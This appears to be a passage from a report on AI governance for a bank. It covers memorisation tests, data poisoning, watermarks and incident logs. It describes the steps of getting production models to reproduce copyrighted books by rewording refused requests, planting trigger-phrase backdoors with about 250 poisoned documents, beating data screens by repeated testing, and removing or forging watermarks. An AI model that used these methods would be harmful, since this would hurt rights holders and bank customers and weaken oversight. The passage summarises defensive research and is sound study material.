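The indemnity is usually the easiest to get, since several large developers offer one to business customers. The bank needs to read the exclusions, because an indemnity may not apply if the bank switches off the supplier's filters, trains the model further or deliberately asks for a copy of someone's work. An indemnity also covers the cost of a problem without showing that the developer had permission, so it is more like insurance than evidence for the bank's assurance case.

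The bank can check the data it adds itself more easily than the supplier's training data. The supplier's EU summary won't cover the documents that the assistant retrieves, because the template's compulsory sections concern only data that a model learns from. Nor will it cover the bank's own examples if the bank uses them to fine-tune the model, or train it further. Fine-tuning on a large enough scale would make the bank a developer under EU law and require it to publish its own summary, but a few thousand letters would be far below that scale.

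For each batch of material, the bank should record the source, the owner, the licence or legal ground, the person who approved it, and the model version or document collection it went into. Old customer letters need extra care because customers wrote them and they are full of personal details. A subscription to a financial news service may let staff read its articles but not let the bank feed them to an assistant.

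The bank can delete a document from the retrieval collection the same day it discovers a mistake, and the assistant will stop finding it. Removing a letter from a fine-tuned model usually means fine-tuning the supplier's original version again without the letter. Material that the bank may later have to remove should stay in the retrieval collection.

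## Experiments on memorised and poisoned training data

When records of a model's training data are missing or wrong, researchers can get some evidence by testing models. They can check whether a model reproduces a particular book or photograph. They can also train models on deliberately corrupted data and measure the damage. Copying matters to the bank because of copyright claims and its customers' privacy. The experiments on corrupted data help it judge how carefully to vet its sources.

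### How to measure memorisation

Memorisation is a model's capacity to reproduce parts of its training data closely or exactly. To measure it, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, take 100 tokens in a row from a book, give the model the first 50, and calculate the probability p that it will produce the other 50 exactly. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so they can multiply the probabilities of those 50 tokens to get p, without sampling thousands of replies.

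That product is usually tiny. Even if a model gave each correct token a 90% probability, p would be only about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as memorised if p is at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token. A model hardly ever reaches that average on prose that wasn't in its training data.

A small p can still matter because people can try more than once. The chance of at least one exact copy in n independent attempts is

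1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 0.01, the chance of at least one success is about 63% after 100 attempts. With p = 0.001, it is about 10% after 100 attempts and about 63% after 1,000.

The formula assumes that every prompt contains the opening of the memorised passage. The bank's customers don't begin questions about a payment with 50 tokens of a novel, so these probabilities are a poor guide to how often the bank's letters would contain text copied from one.

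### Books in models that anyone can download

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. They moved through each book ten characters at a time and calculated how much of its text fell inside at least one passage the model could reproduce.

Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. Given only the opening words of the Harry Potter novel, it reproduced almost the whole text.

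| Model | Book | Share of book with p of at least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

An average would hide these differences between books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, so Meta could truthfully call memorisation rare, even though the model had memorised much of *1984*. None of the models had memorised much of *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. Cooper and colleagues point out that such differences make class actions harder, since authors in the same class may have very different evidence.

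To check for false alarms, they ran the test on four books published in 2025, after Llama's training had ended. Only copyright notices and popular quotations passed the threshold. The test can therefore show that a model has seen a passage, but not necessarily that it saw the passage in the book being tested.

### Books in commercial models

Companies that sell access to a model usually add refusals and filters. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four such products in August and September 2025. They gave each model the start of a book, asked it to continue word for word, and kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied straight away. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers tried altered versions of the request until one worked.

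Researchers recovered 95.8% of the text of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini, 70.3% from Grok and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Claude began reproducing the text after 258 altered requests, while GPT-4.1 needed 5,179 and then refused to continue past the first chapter.

Ahmed and colleagues warn against ranking the models by these figures, which come from single runs with different settings for each model. GPT-4.1's 4.0% also reflects its refusals, and the model may have memorised far more than the researchers extracted. The Harry Potter results aren't typical either, since most of the experiments on the eleven copyrighted books tested recovered 10% or less.

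All four models are now old, and newer ones may have better safeguards. But the procedure still worked on some of the systems in December 2025, three months after the researchers had reported it to the companies.

### Pictures, songs and code

For images, the best-known experiment is *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), by Carlini, Hayes and colleagues. They took the 350,000 most duplicated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data and used the model to generate 500 pictures from each caption. The model reproduced about 100 of the originals almost exactly, or fewer than one in 3,000, even though these were the pictures most likely to be copied. The hiker's photograph, which appeared on one small blog, is at much less risk than a stock photograph that hundreds of sites use.

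In *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code*, Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen (2024) found that the model CodeGen-Mono-16B reproduced 47% of the training passages they had already identified as potentially extractable. The rate for all its training code would be lower. A match on a short function is also weak evidence of copying, because two programmers may independently write the same three lines.

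The most prominent finding on music comes from a court. In July 2026 the Munich regional court found that the song generator Suno had memorised music, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). The case involved six sample compositions, too few to estimate how common such copying is.

### Guessing whether an item was in the training set

Models memorise only a small part of their training data, so a failed extraction doesn't show that the developer left a work out. When extraction fails, testers can use membership inference to guess whether an item was in the training set, usually from the probability that the model assigns to it. Models tend to assign slightly higher probabilities to text from their training than to similar new text, so the tester sets a cut-off and guesses that anything above it was in the training set.

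Large language models respond almost the same way to documents they were trained on as to new ones. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried several tests of whether a document was in the training data, using models of up to 12 billion parameters whose training data is public. In most settings the tests barely beat guessing. A large model may see a document only once among billions, and documents outside the training set share many phrases with those in it. Some earlier tests had looked better because they compared older articles from the training set with newer articles from outside it, so they could succeed by detecting the date.

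Suppose the hiker tries a test that flags 60% of the pages a developer used and 50% of those it didn't. If she initially thought there was an even chance that the developer had used her blog, a flag would raise that chance to only about 55%. She also can't verify the 50% figure, because she would need a copy of the same model trained without her blog. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) make this argument in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*.

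A site owner who plans ahead can get stronger evidence that a model was trained on her page. She generates 1,000 random strings, publishes one on the page and keeps the rest private. If a later model assigns the published string a higher probability than any of the other 999, the probability of that happening by chance is one in 1,000. The method does not work for copies that crawlers made before she added the string.

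### A few hundred poisoned documents

Poisoning means planting material in training data to change how a model behaves. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that an attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute conducted the study jointly.

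"Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples" describes experiments that trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a trigger. The trigger was a particular phrase that made the model produce gibberish. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant the backdoor at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the tokens in the largest model's training data.

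Random spot checks would almost certainly miss poisoned documents this rare, as with the suspected abuse images in LAION-5B, so a developer has to vet where documents come from.

Gibberish is easy to teach and measure, though. The main experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could teach something subtler, such as waiving fees for one fraudster, or that a harmful backdoor would survive the safety training that commercial models receive. Leading models are also far larger than 13 billion parameters.

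Some attacks may need more poisoned examples as the dataset grows. Souly and colleagues found that the number needed stayed constant in fine-tuning too, but a forum post, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, describes a fine-tuning attack in which the percentage of poisoned examples mattered. In that attack, 2,000 poisoned examples among 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 among 6,000. This is possibly because the attack changed the model's attitudes to people and institutions, which ordinary examples may counteract. When an attack uses a rare trigger phrase instead, clean data almost never contains the phrase and so can't teach the model to ignore it.

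Clean data doesn't reliably cancel out poisoned data, either. In the same forum post, a model was trained on clean examples mixed with poisoned ones that linked Ronald Reagan and Catholicism. The model described Catholicism more favourably when a prompt mentioned Reagan. It didn't describe Reagan more favourably when a prompt mentioned Catholicism, so the attack isn't dependable. Even so, the bank shouldn't assume that 10,000 good letters will offset a bad batch.

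### Screening training data for harm

Some training data causes harmful behaviour on subjects the data doesn't cover. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on deliberately insecure code made it give malicious replies to unrelated questions, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) builds on this discovery. An obvious defence is to have another model screen the data before training.

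That defence is weaker if an attacker can test against it many times. Suppose a dishonest seller of example conversations writes many batches of harmful ones, runs them through the screen and keeps only what passes. Everything on sale would then have passed the screen, including any harm it can't detect.

Anyone can practise evading a screening tool that is sold to the public, which most attackers can't do with a developer's private screen. If the bank is considering buying a set of example conversations, a clean result from a public tool is a reason to keep considering it, but the bank still needs to find out who wrote the conversations and how.

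Poisoning experiments on small models can show that an attack is possible, but not how well it would work on the bank's much larger model. Extra safety training might protect a large model, or a large model might pick up a subtle pattern more easily. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, a 2023 paper, found that larger models were more vulnerable and that an attack could work with as few as 100 poisoned examples. So it would be unwise to rely on size as a defence.

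### GEMA v OpenAI and Getty v Stability AI

GEMA, which collects royalties for German composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. It had found that simple requests, such as one for the chorus of "Atemlos", made ChatGPT reproduce lyrics, sometimes exactly. Meese (2025) reports in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* that the court accepted the match between lyrics and output as proof of memorisation without knowing what was in the training data.

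In November 2025 the court held that both the model and its outputs contained unlawful copies. The legal exception for text and data mining covered compiling the data but not the copies that training left in the model. The court rejected OpenAI's objection that ChatGPT only strings together likely words and doesn't always answer the same way. It ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics, pay damages and disclose its related revenue.

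The court also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs because the prompts were so simple. It accepted that a user who provokes a copy might take over that responsibility. By this reasoning, an output that takes 5,179 altered requests to produce would be a weaker basis for a claim about outputs than one that takes a single question, though it would still be evidence that the model contains a copy.

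OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, and the case could eventually reach the EU's Court of Justice, according to the law firm MME (2026). In July 2026 the Munich court ruled for GEMA against Suno, which has to pay damages, according to *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026). The Freelance reports that the judges compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which stores a picture or song with some loss of detail.

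The English High Court had reached the opposite conclusion about Stable Diffusion in November 2025, in a case that the photo agency Getty Images brought against the model's maker, Stability AI. SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case* reports that Getty dropped its claim about training because it couldn't show enough of a link to the UK, and dropped its claim about outputs after Stability blocked the prompts. The judge then had to decide whether the model itself was an "infringing copy", and ruled that it wasn't because the model weights "do not store an infringing copy" (quoted by the law firm Wiggin, 2025). Getty won only a narrow trade mark claim about old versions, according to CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI*.

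The difference is partly due to the evidence. GEMA showed the court that the model output its lyrics. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, in London, the evidence was that the weights had never held copies of Getty's photographs, according to Adde (2026). That doesn't settle the matter for every picture, since Carlini and colleagues had already recovered about 100 others from Stable Diffusion.

Getty has permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", and argues that the term doesn't require an actual copy (Tobitt, 2025, *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is ‘damp squib’*). The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. In the EU, an adviser to the Court of Justice has suggested that Google could be liable when Gemini's replies infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get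 Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The judges in both Californian fair-use rulings of June 2025 said that the authors who sued had not produced compelling evidence of copying in outputs, Ahmed and colleagues note.

### Controls, and how well they work

Removing duplicates from the training data is the best-supported control against memorisation. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022), Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found that if a passage appeared ten times in the training data, models produced it about 1,000 times as often as a passage that appeared once. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2022), Lee, Ippolito and colleagues cut memorised output to about a tenth. But deduplication won't catch a popular novel spread across thousands of web pages, each quoting a different excerpt, or 250 poisoned documents with different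 wording.

Output filters compare each reply with protected text and block matches. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter that stopped every exact copy but let lightly altered copies through. A filter also leaves the copy inside the model, which the Munich court treated as an infringement in its own right. Conventus Law therefore suggests that developers may need licences or retraining as well as filters.

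A signed dataset includes a digital fingerprint of every file, so a developer can check whether anything has changed since the builder approved it. This matters for collections like LAION, which are lists of links to files that can change. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated that spending $60 on expired web addresses would have given them control of 0.01% of either of two large image collections, or about 40,000 pictures in the smaller one. Fingerprints would expose any replaced pictures, but they would also reject harmless changes such as resizing. They can't detect poisoning that occurred before the builder signed the dataset.

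The bank itself can repeat its release tests after fine-tuning. It can also test for memorisation by adding letters about a few invented customers, with random eight-digit account numbers, to the fine-tuning data, then asking the fine-tuned model to complete those numbers. A random guess has a 1 in 100 million chance of being right, so a single correct answer shows that the model has memorised account details and could leak real ones.

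Backdoors are harder to find, because testers who don't know the trigger will probably never type it. *Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks on Language Models using Influence Function* (Li, 2025) proposes a method that doesn't require knowing the trigger. It measures how strongly each training example influences the model, reverses the sentiment of the text and looks for examples whose influence responds unusually. Other defences have worked less well. Filtering gave only moderate protection in the 2023 experiment and reduced accuracy somewhat, and the defences tried against Phantom Transfer had little effect.

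The bank has more control over who writes its fine-tuning data. An outsider can send it 250 strange letters but can't write the replies. If the bank fine-tunes the model only on replies that named staff wrote or approved, and doesn't train it to imitate customers' letters, an attacker would need help from inside the bank to teach the model to make a false promise.

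## Tests of watermarks and provenance records on outputs

Once the assistant's letters, pictures and speech leave the bank, people may not be able to tell that a machine made them. A leaflet picture, for example, can end up on a stranger's phone with nothing to show who made it or how. The loan score never raised this problem because it is a number in the bank's own records.

Some governments therefore require generative systems to mark their output. According to guidelines from the European Commission (2026), the EU's rule is meant to let people distinguish generated content from other content and check where it came from. The guidelines exclude short sequences of numbers and systems that only rank existing items, so the rule does not cover the bank's score or a film service's recommendations.

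### Signed records

One way to mark a picture is to attach a signed record to its file. The leading standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe and Microsoft lead. Information Age reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI moved to support it in 2024.

Suppose the bank's image tool generates a picture of a couple reading a loan statement. The tool writes a record stating that a generative model made the picture, and when. It then adds a hash, a short code calculated from the picture that changes if anyone alters the picture. It signs the record with a secret key, attaches a certificate identifying the key's owner, and stores the record, signature and certificate in the picture's file.

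Software that verifies the picture recalculates the hash, checks the signature with the matching public key, and checks whether a trusted body issued the certificate. If a designer crops the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a new signed record that refers to the old one.

The signature on a provenance record reveals changes to the record, but anyone can delete the whole record, and the file then looks like one that never had any. "Tamperproof", the term used by ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, is therefore too strong. People can also lose the record by accident when they take a screenshot, which creates a new file from the pixels on the screen. Many platforms also re-save uploaded pictures and drop the attached data. DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026) points out that a picture may pass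 through an editing tool, a content management system and an agency before it reaches the public, and could lose its record at each step.

A detailed record can also reveal too much about the person who made the picture. WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation, asked the drafters of the EU's code of practice to let companies remove personal information from records on request or when it isn't needed.

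### How a text watermark works

Text copied from a chat window has no file to hold a provenance record, so the mark has to be in the words. Researchers at the University of Maryland described the best-known method in 2023. Before the model picks each word, the software uses a secret key and the previous word to select a share γ of the vocabulary, then makes the selected words slightly more likely. The selection changes at every step, so readers don't notice a pattern, but a detector with the key can reconstruct each selection and count how many words in the text came from it.

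If G of the T words are favoured, the detector calculates

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The numerator is the number of favoured words beyond what chance would produce, and the denominator is the typical size of chance variation. With γ = 0.5 and 65% favoured words, a 200-word letter has 130 favoured words instead of the expected 100, and z is 4.2. About one unmarked text in 90,000 would score that high. For a 25-word text with the same share, z is only 1.5, which about one unmarked text in 15 would reach.

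The excess grows in proportion to the length of the text, while chance variation grows with the square root of the length, so doubling z takes four times as many words. The table below uses a cut-off of 4, which about one in 32,000 unmarked texts would reach. It assumes that each word in a marked text independently has a 65% chance of being favoured.

| Words | Typical z | Marked texts that reach the cut-off |
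|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.5 | Under 1% |
| 100 | 3.0 | About 17% |
| 200 | 4.2 | About 59% |
| 400 | 6.0 | About 98% |

Lowering the cut-off to 2 would catch more marked texts, but it would also flag about one unmarked text in 44.

Even a long text is hard to mark if the model has little choice of words. The assistant can't replace "£214.60" or "1 July" with a favoured alternative. Source code is harder still to mark, since often only one symbol can come next without breaking the program, and programmers routinely rename and rearrange the parts where the model did have a choice. The Commission's guidelines leave source code out of the marking rule for a different reason, which is that its purpose is to run on a computer rather than to inform a reader.

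### Pictures, sound and registries

A picture gives a watermark much more room, because software can change thousands of pixels slightly without anyone noticing. Some methods add the watermark after the picture is finished, while others add it as the model generates the picture. If the watermark is a string of 48 bits, a detector reading an unmarked picture should match about 24 of them by luck. If the detector declares a match at 41 or more, an unmarked picture has about a one in three million chance of a false alarm, provided the bits read from unmarked pictures are random. This threshold allows seven wrong bits, so the mark can survive some damage.

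Audio watermarks work similarly, with faint changes spread through the recording. The bank's calls are a difficult case because a phone line discards high frequencies and compresses the rest. A tester should record the call at the customer's end and run the detector on that recording, since testing the original audio would show only that the assistant added the mark.

With a fingerprint registry, the developer stores a compact description of each output and later compares suspect files with the collection, without adding anything to the content. This still works after someone deletes the signed record, and moderate edits may not prevent a match. But it finds only outputs that the developer registered, and two different pictures may occasionally have similar fingerprints. For text, a developer can store the words themselves, but this would mean keeping copies of customers' letters. A match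 on a sentence such as "Your payment is due on 1 July" is also weak evidence, because anyone could have written it.

### What survives editing

Researchers usually test a watermark by marking a large set of outputs, checking that the detector finds nearly all of them, then editing the outputs and running the detector again. Results from 2025 and 2026 vary with the method and the false-alarm rate but are fairly consistent overall.

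| Mark | Before editing | After ordinary edits | After deliberate removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed record | Found if the file is intact | Often gone after an upload, always after a screenshot | Gone; deletion takes no skill |
| Text watermark | Found in most long texts | Usually survives a few changed words; weakens with rewording or translation | Often undetectable after another model paraphrases it |
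| Image watermark | Found in nearly all pictures | The better ones mostly survive compression and resizing | Specialised attacks remove many or most |
| Audio watermark | Found in nearly all recordings | Mixed; added noise and compression defeat some methods | Software that rebuilds the speech often removes it |

The formula for text helps explain why rewording weakens the watermark so much. Changing a word removes the evidence from that word and also changes the selection for the next one. If someone replaces one word in five at random in the 200-word letter, only 64% of neighbouring pairs stay intact, and the typical z falls from 4.2 to about 2.7.

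In 2025, researchers at the University of Waterloo published UnMarker, an attack on image watermarks that needs neither the key nor access to the detector. It reduced detection of the most resistant watermark they tested to 43%. The winners of a separate removal contest reported the same year that they had removed about 95% of the watermarks with little visible damage to the images. Both results came from deliberate attacks by skilled people, so they are a poor guide to whether a watermark survives ordinary use, such as a customer forwarding a leaflet.

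A 2025 comparison of nine audio watermarks found that none survived every kind of distortion tested. Losing the mark matters less when the distortion would also ruin the recording for a listener, as some of these would. Attacks that use a neural codec to compress and reconstruct speech are more worrying, because the codec may discard the faint changes that carry the mark while the voice remains clear.

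### Can a watermark be impossible to remove?

*Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), by Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, proves that, under two assumptions, an attacker with reasonable computing power can remove any watermark without clearly lowering the quality of the output.

The attack on a watermarked letter replaces a random phrase, keeps the change if the letter is still good, and repeats this many times. Eventually the result is close to a random draw from all the good letters that could answer the same request. A usable detector must classify almost all of those letters as unwatermarked, or it would constantly flag human writing, so it will almost certainly classify this one as unwatermarked too. The attacker doesn't need to know the key or how the watermark works.

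The proof assumes that the attacker can judge whether a changed version is still good. It also assumes that random changes preserve quality reasonably often and can lead to most other good answers in enough steps. Zhang and colleagues argue that better models will make both assumptions easier to satisfy, because judging a text is usually easier than writing one. The process may still take hundreds of steps, and an imperfect judge will let some errors in. A letter that must state exact amounts and dates gives the attacker fewer safe changes to make, but it also leaves little room for a watermark.

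The theorem is a good reason not to rely on watermarks against determined fraudsters, who could in any case use an open model with the watermark switched off. It does not apply to people who never try to remove the mark, and who probably produce most of the generated content that the public sees.

### Forged marks

An attacker can also forge a watermark on content the model didn't produce. In 2024 researchers at ETH Zurich sent many requests to a watermarked language model and worked out which words it favoured. For less than $50 they could produce text that the detector wrongly attributed to the model more than 80% of the time.

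A simpler forgery alters text that already carries a genuine mark. A fraudster could take a 400-word letter from the bank's assistant and change only the account number for repayments. The letter's z would still be about 6, and a detector would correctly attribute most of it to the bank's model. The mark survives this edit because it is designed to survive harmless ones. A signed record does better here, because any change to the file breaks the match with the hash.

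Signing systems can fail too. In September 2025 Nikon revoked certificates for one of its cameras after a user got it to sign a picture that another camera had taken. AI marks could also be used to discredit real photographs. For example, someone can run a picture of a police beating through an AI editor, make a trivial change and cite the resulting mark as evidence that the whole scene is fake.

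### Do platforms keep the marks?

A watermark or provenance record helps the public only if the platform where people see the content keeps it and shows it. In 2025 Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, put 516 AI-generated posts on several large platforms, which correctly labelled only about 30% of them. That year the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with a signed provenance record to eight platforms. Only one told viewers that the video was artificial, in a description they had to open.

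The newspaper tested only one video, which is too little to estimate a failure rate. Indicator's sample is large enough that the sampling error is only about four percentage points, but its result depends on which image and video tools its staff chose. Both audits predate the European duties, and the platforms may have improved since. Even so, a developer could report that it marks 100% of its pictures while most viewers never see any sign of the marks.

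The bank can run a smaller audit on its own work. It could generate 100 leaflet pictures, pass them through its design software and website, download them as a customer would, and count how many still have their provenance records and watermarks. DLA Piper recommends that buyers ask suppliers whether the marks survive the edits expected in their own environment, and get an answer they can test.

### Article 50 and the code of practice

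Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to mark generated text, images, audio and video in a way that can be detected. The bank may have this duty, because under the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* a provider can be a company that has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name. The bank could rely on its supplier's marks but would remain responsible for them.

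The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), which the Commission published on 10 June, sets out a voluntary way to comply with the Act. No single technique currently meets all the Act's requirements, so in most cases the code calls for at least two layers of marking, a signed record and an invisible watermark. It doesn't name a standard for the record, but IPTC (2026), a standards body for news media, concludes that only C2PA fits the description. Registries are optional and can't replace the record or the watermark.

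Text in a chat window needs only the watermark, and text shorter than 200 tokens needs none. That cutoff is low, because by the formula above a weak watermark would often go undetected in a 200-token text.

Developers must also provide a detection tool, normally for free. They may restrict detection of text watermarks to verified experts, such as regulators and researchers, because the results are less reliable. The code requires tests against screenshots, cropping, paraphrasing, printing and scanning, and deliberate attacks, but sets no maximum error rate. Each company uses its own benchmarks until the field agrees on shared ones. Fact-checkers currently have to try each company's tool, according to IPTC. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together.

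Deployers have a separate duty to label deepfakes and published text on matters of public interest in a way people can see or hear. A deepfake doesn't have to show a real person, so a lifelike picture of an invented borrower could count if readers would take it for a photograph. The code offers a free "AI" icon and requires a short spoken notice for audio deepfakes.

| The bank's output | Hidden marks | Label |
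|---|---|---|
| Letter sent as a PDF | Signed record, plus a watermark unless the text is very short | None for a private letter |
| Long reply in a chat | Watermark | Notice that the customer is dealing with a machine |
| Realistic leaflet picture | Signed record and watermark | "AI" icon if the picture counts as a deepfake |
| Published article on interest rates | Watermark, plus a signed record if the file can hold one | "AI" icon, unless the editing exception applies |
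| Source code | None | None |

The editing exception applies when someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing the article and either a person has reviewed its substance or an editor has exercised control over it. The Commission says checking spelling or grammar isn't enough. Outside the news media, the code requires a written policy and a named person or organisation, but not a record of each review. This makes the exception easy to use but hard to audit. A bank that wants evidence should record who approved each article and what they changed.

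The duties began on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) confirms that systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output. Deployers had no such extension for their labels. The maximum fine is the same as for the training-data summaries. The guidelines themselves apply only after formal adoption in all EU languages, according to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026).

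By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed the code, including 103 for the developers' section, according to the European Commission (2026). The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The published list doesn't include Midjourney or xAI, the developer behind the Grok image episode, but both have to comply with Article 50 whether or not they sign.

### China and California

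China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025. They require visible or audible labels in many common uses. Files must also contain hidden data that identifies the content as AI-generated and names the company responsible. Platforms must check for that data and tell users whether a post is confirmed, likely or suspected AI content.

California's AI Transparency Act applies to developers of image, audio and video systems with more than a million monthly users. These developers must add hidden marks, offer users a visible label and provide a free detection tool. An amendment delayed the start date from January to 2 August 2026 and added duties for large platforms from 2027.

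| | EU | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated text | Yes, with exceptions | Yes | No |
| Hidden marks | Usually a signed record and a watermark under the code | Data in the file; watermarks encouraged | Required |
| Visible labels | Deepfakes and some published text | Many common uses | Developer must offer the option |
| Public detection tool | Required | Not the main approach | Required |
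| Platforms | Code encourages them to keep marks | Must check for marks and label posts | Must preserve and show provenance data from 2027 |

The EU code is the most demanding on watermarking, but China and California deal more directly with the failure that Indicator and the Washington Post found. The code only encourages platforms to preserve signed records, and a developer has little influence over what happens to a picture after someone uploads it.

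### Too many labels?

Google signed the EU code but objected to part of the approach. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Massin (2026), who heads Google's public policy work with the EU institutions, warns that overlapping labels and legal notices could make it harder for people to get clear context. Massin also argues that regulation is adding complexity while the technology is still developing. Trade associations including BSA similarly asked for simpler, less prescriptive guidelines.

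Overlapping labels are a reasonable concern. A leaflet picture might carry the EU icon, a platform's own notice and a label from the image tool, and people who see such notices everywhere may stop reading them. They may also assume that an unlabelled picture is real, which would help anyone who removes the marks.

But the objection applies mainly to visible labels. Hidden marks don't clutter the screen, and the EU requires visible labels only for deepfakes and some published text. A common icon could reduce the confusion if platforms used it instead of their own. In user tests for the code, people found icons with a word such as "modified" clearer than those without one.

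The best argument for a legal duty to mark outputs is that marks become more useful as more developers add them. If only half of all image tools mark their pictures, a missing mark is very weak evidence that a picture is real, and a company that pays for marking and detection gets only part of the benefit. A legal duty can get companies to add marks when they wouldn't do so on their own, though it won't stop a fraudster running an altered open model at home. It is therefore easier to justify for hidden marks and shared detection tools than for more visible labels.

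## Logs, monitoring and incident reports from deployed systems

If the bank's assistant writes a letter promising something the bank doesn't allow, a watermark can show that the assistant wrote it, but the bank needs a log to find out why it made the promise. A log is a record the system writes automatically each time it does something. Monitoring also depends on logs, and much of what outsiders know about misbehaving AI agents comes from logs that a developer agreed to share.

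### The record of one letter

On 24 June a customer who has lost her job asks whether she can skip July's payment on her personal loan. The assistant replies that she can. She skips it, the bank charges her a late fee, and in August she complains. By then the bank would want to have this record:

| Field | Entry for this letter | What the bank can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time and reference number | 24 June, 14:07, conversation 88213 | Which rules and fees applied that day |
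| Model version | The model requested and the exact version that answered | Whether a supplier's update caused the mistake |
| Prompt version | Version 41 of the bank's instructions | Whether the bank's own change caused it |
| Input | Her message and any attachments | Whether she said which loan she meant |
| Retrieved documents | Three documents, with a fingerprint of each | Whether the assistant invented the promise or copied it |
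| Output | The draft and the letter as sent | What the bank promised her |
| Filter results | Promise filter scored 0.31, under its limit of 0.50 | Whether the filter missed the promise or never ran |
| Tool actions | Looked up her balance, changed nothing | Whether the assistant entered a payment holiday on her account |
| Human decision | A named clerk approved it unchanged after nine seconds | Whether anyone read it |

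One of the three documents is the bank's page on payment holidays for mortgages. The customer hadn't said which kind of loan she had, and the assistant applied the bank's mortgage rule to a different kind of loan. The bank can now search the log for every other letter that drew on the same page. Suppose it finds 212, and staff who read them find the same mistake in nine, all sent to customers who haven't complained. If the log had left out the retrieved documents, the bank would have refunded the first customer and missed the other nine.

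Asking the assistant the same question again in August wouldn't replace the log, because its answer may vary each time and somebody may have edited the mortgage page since June. In the monitoring framework from *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026), the system therefore stores a fingerprint of each version of the document collection and logs what it retrieved for every request, in enough detail to reconstruct what the model read. The log format in *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) has separate fields for the model a user requested and the model that ran, which can differ if a supplier points a general model name at a new version.

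It is easy to record too little in the last field, because "approved" shows only that a clerk pressed a button. Here the review took nine seconds, which is too short to read a full letter, so the bank learns that its human review failed as well as its filter.

### Calls, pictures and code

Ordinary telephone audio takes 64 kilobits a second in each direction, so a five-minute call with both voices takes up about 4.8 megabytes. At 10,000 calls a day, six months of recordings would fill nearly nine terabytes. That much storage is affordable, but review is slow, since a clerk who can read a letter in two minutes needs five to listen to the call. The bank should keep the two voices on separate tracks so that reviewers can hear when the assistant talks over a caller.

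For leaflet pictures, the log needs the finished file, the request, any photograph staff supplied and the name of the campaign, so that reviewers can look at all of a campaign's pictures together. If someone uploads an illegal picture, keeping a copy in the log may itself be a crime, even if it is kept as evidence, so the bank needs legal advice beforehand on what to report and what to delete.

Code keeps changing after the assistant has written it. The bank's version-control system records who submitted each change but, as Kainan and Hershman point out, not which AI session produced it, which model and tools that session used, or whether the change was a response to hidden instructions. They propose a signed record that links each session's log to the resulting change. The signature doesn't show that the record is complete or true, and, as with a picture's provenance record, someone can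 still delete it. Kainan and Hershman, who work for the software company JFrog, describe a design but report no results from its use.

### The monitoring cycle

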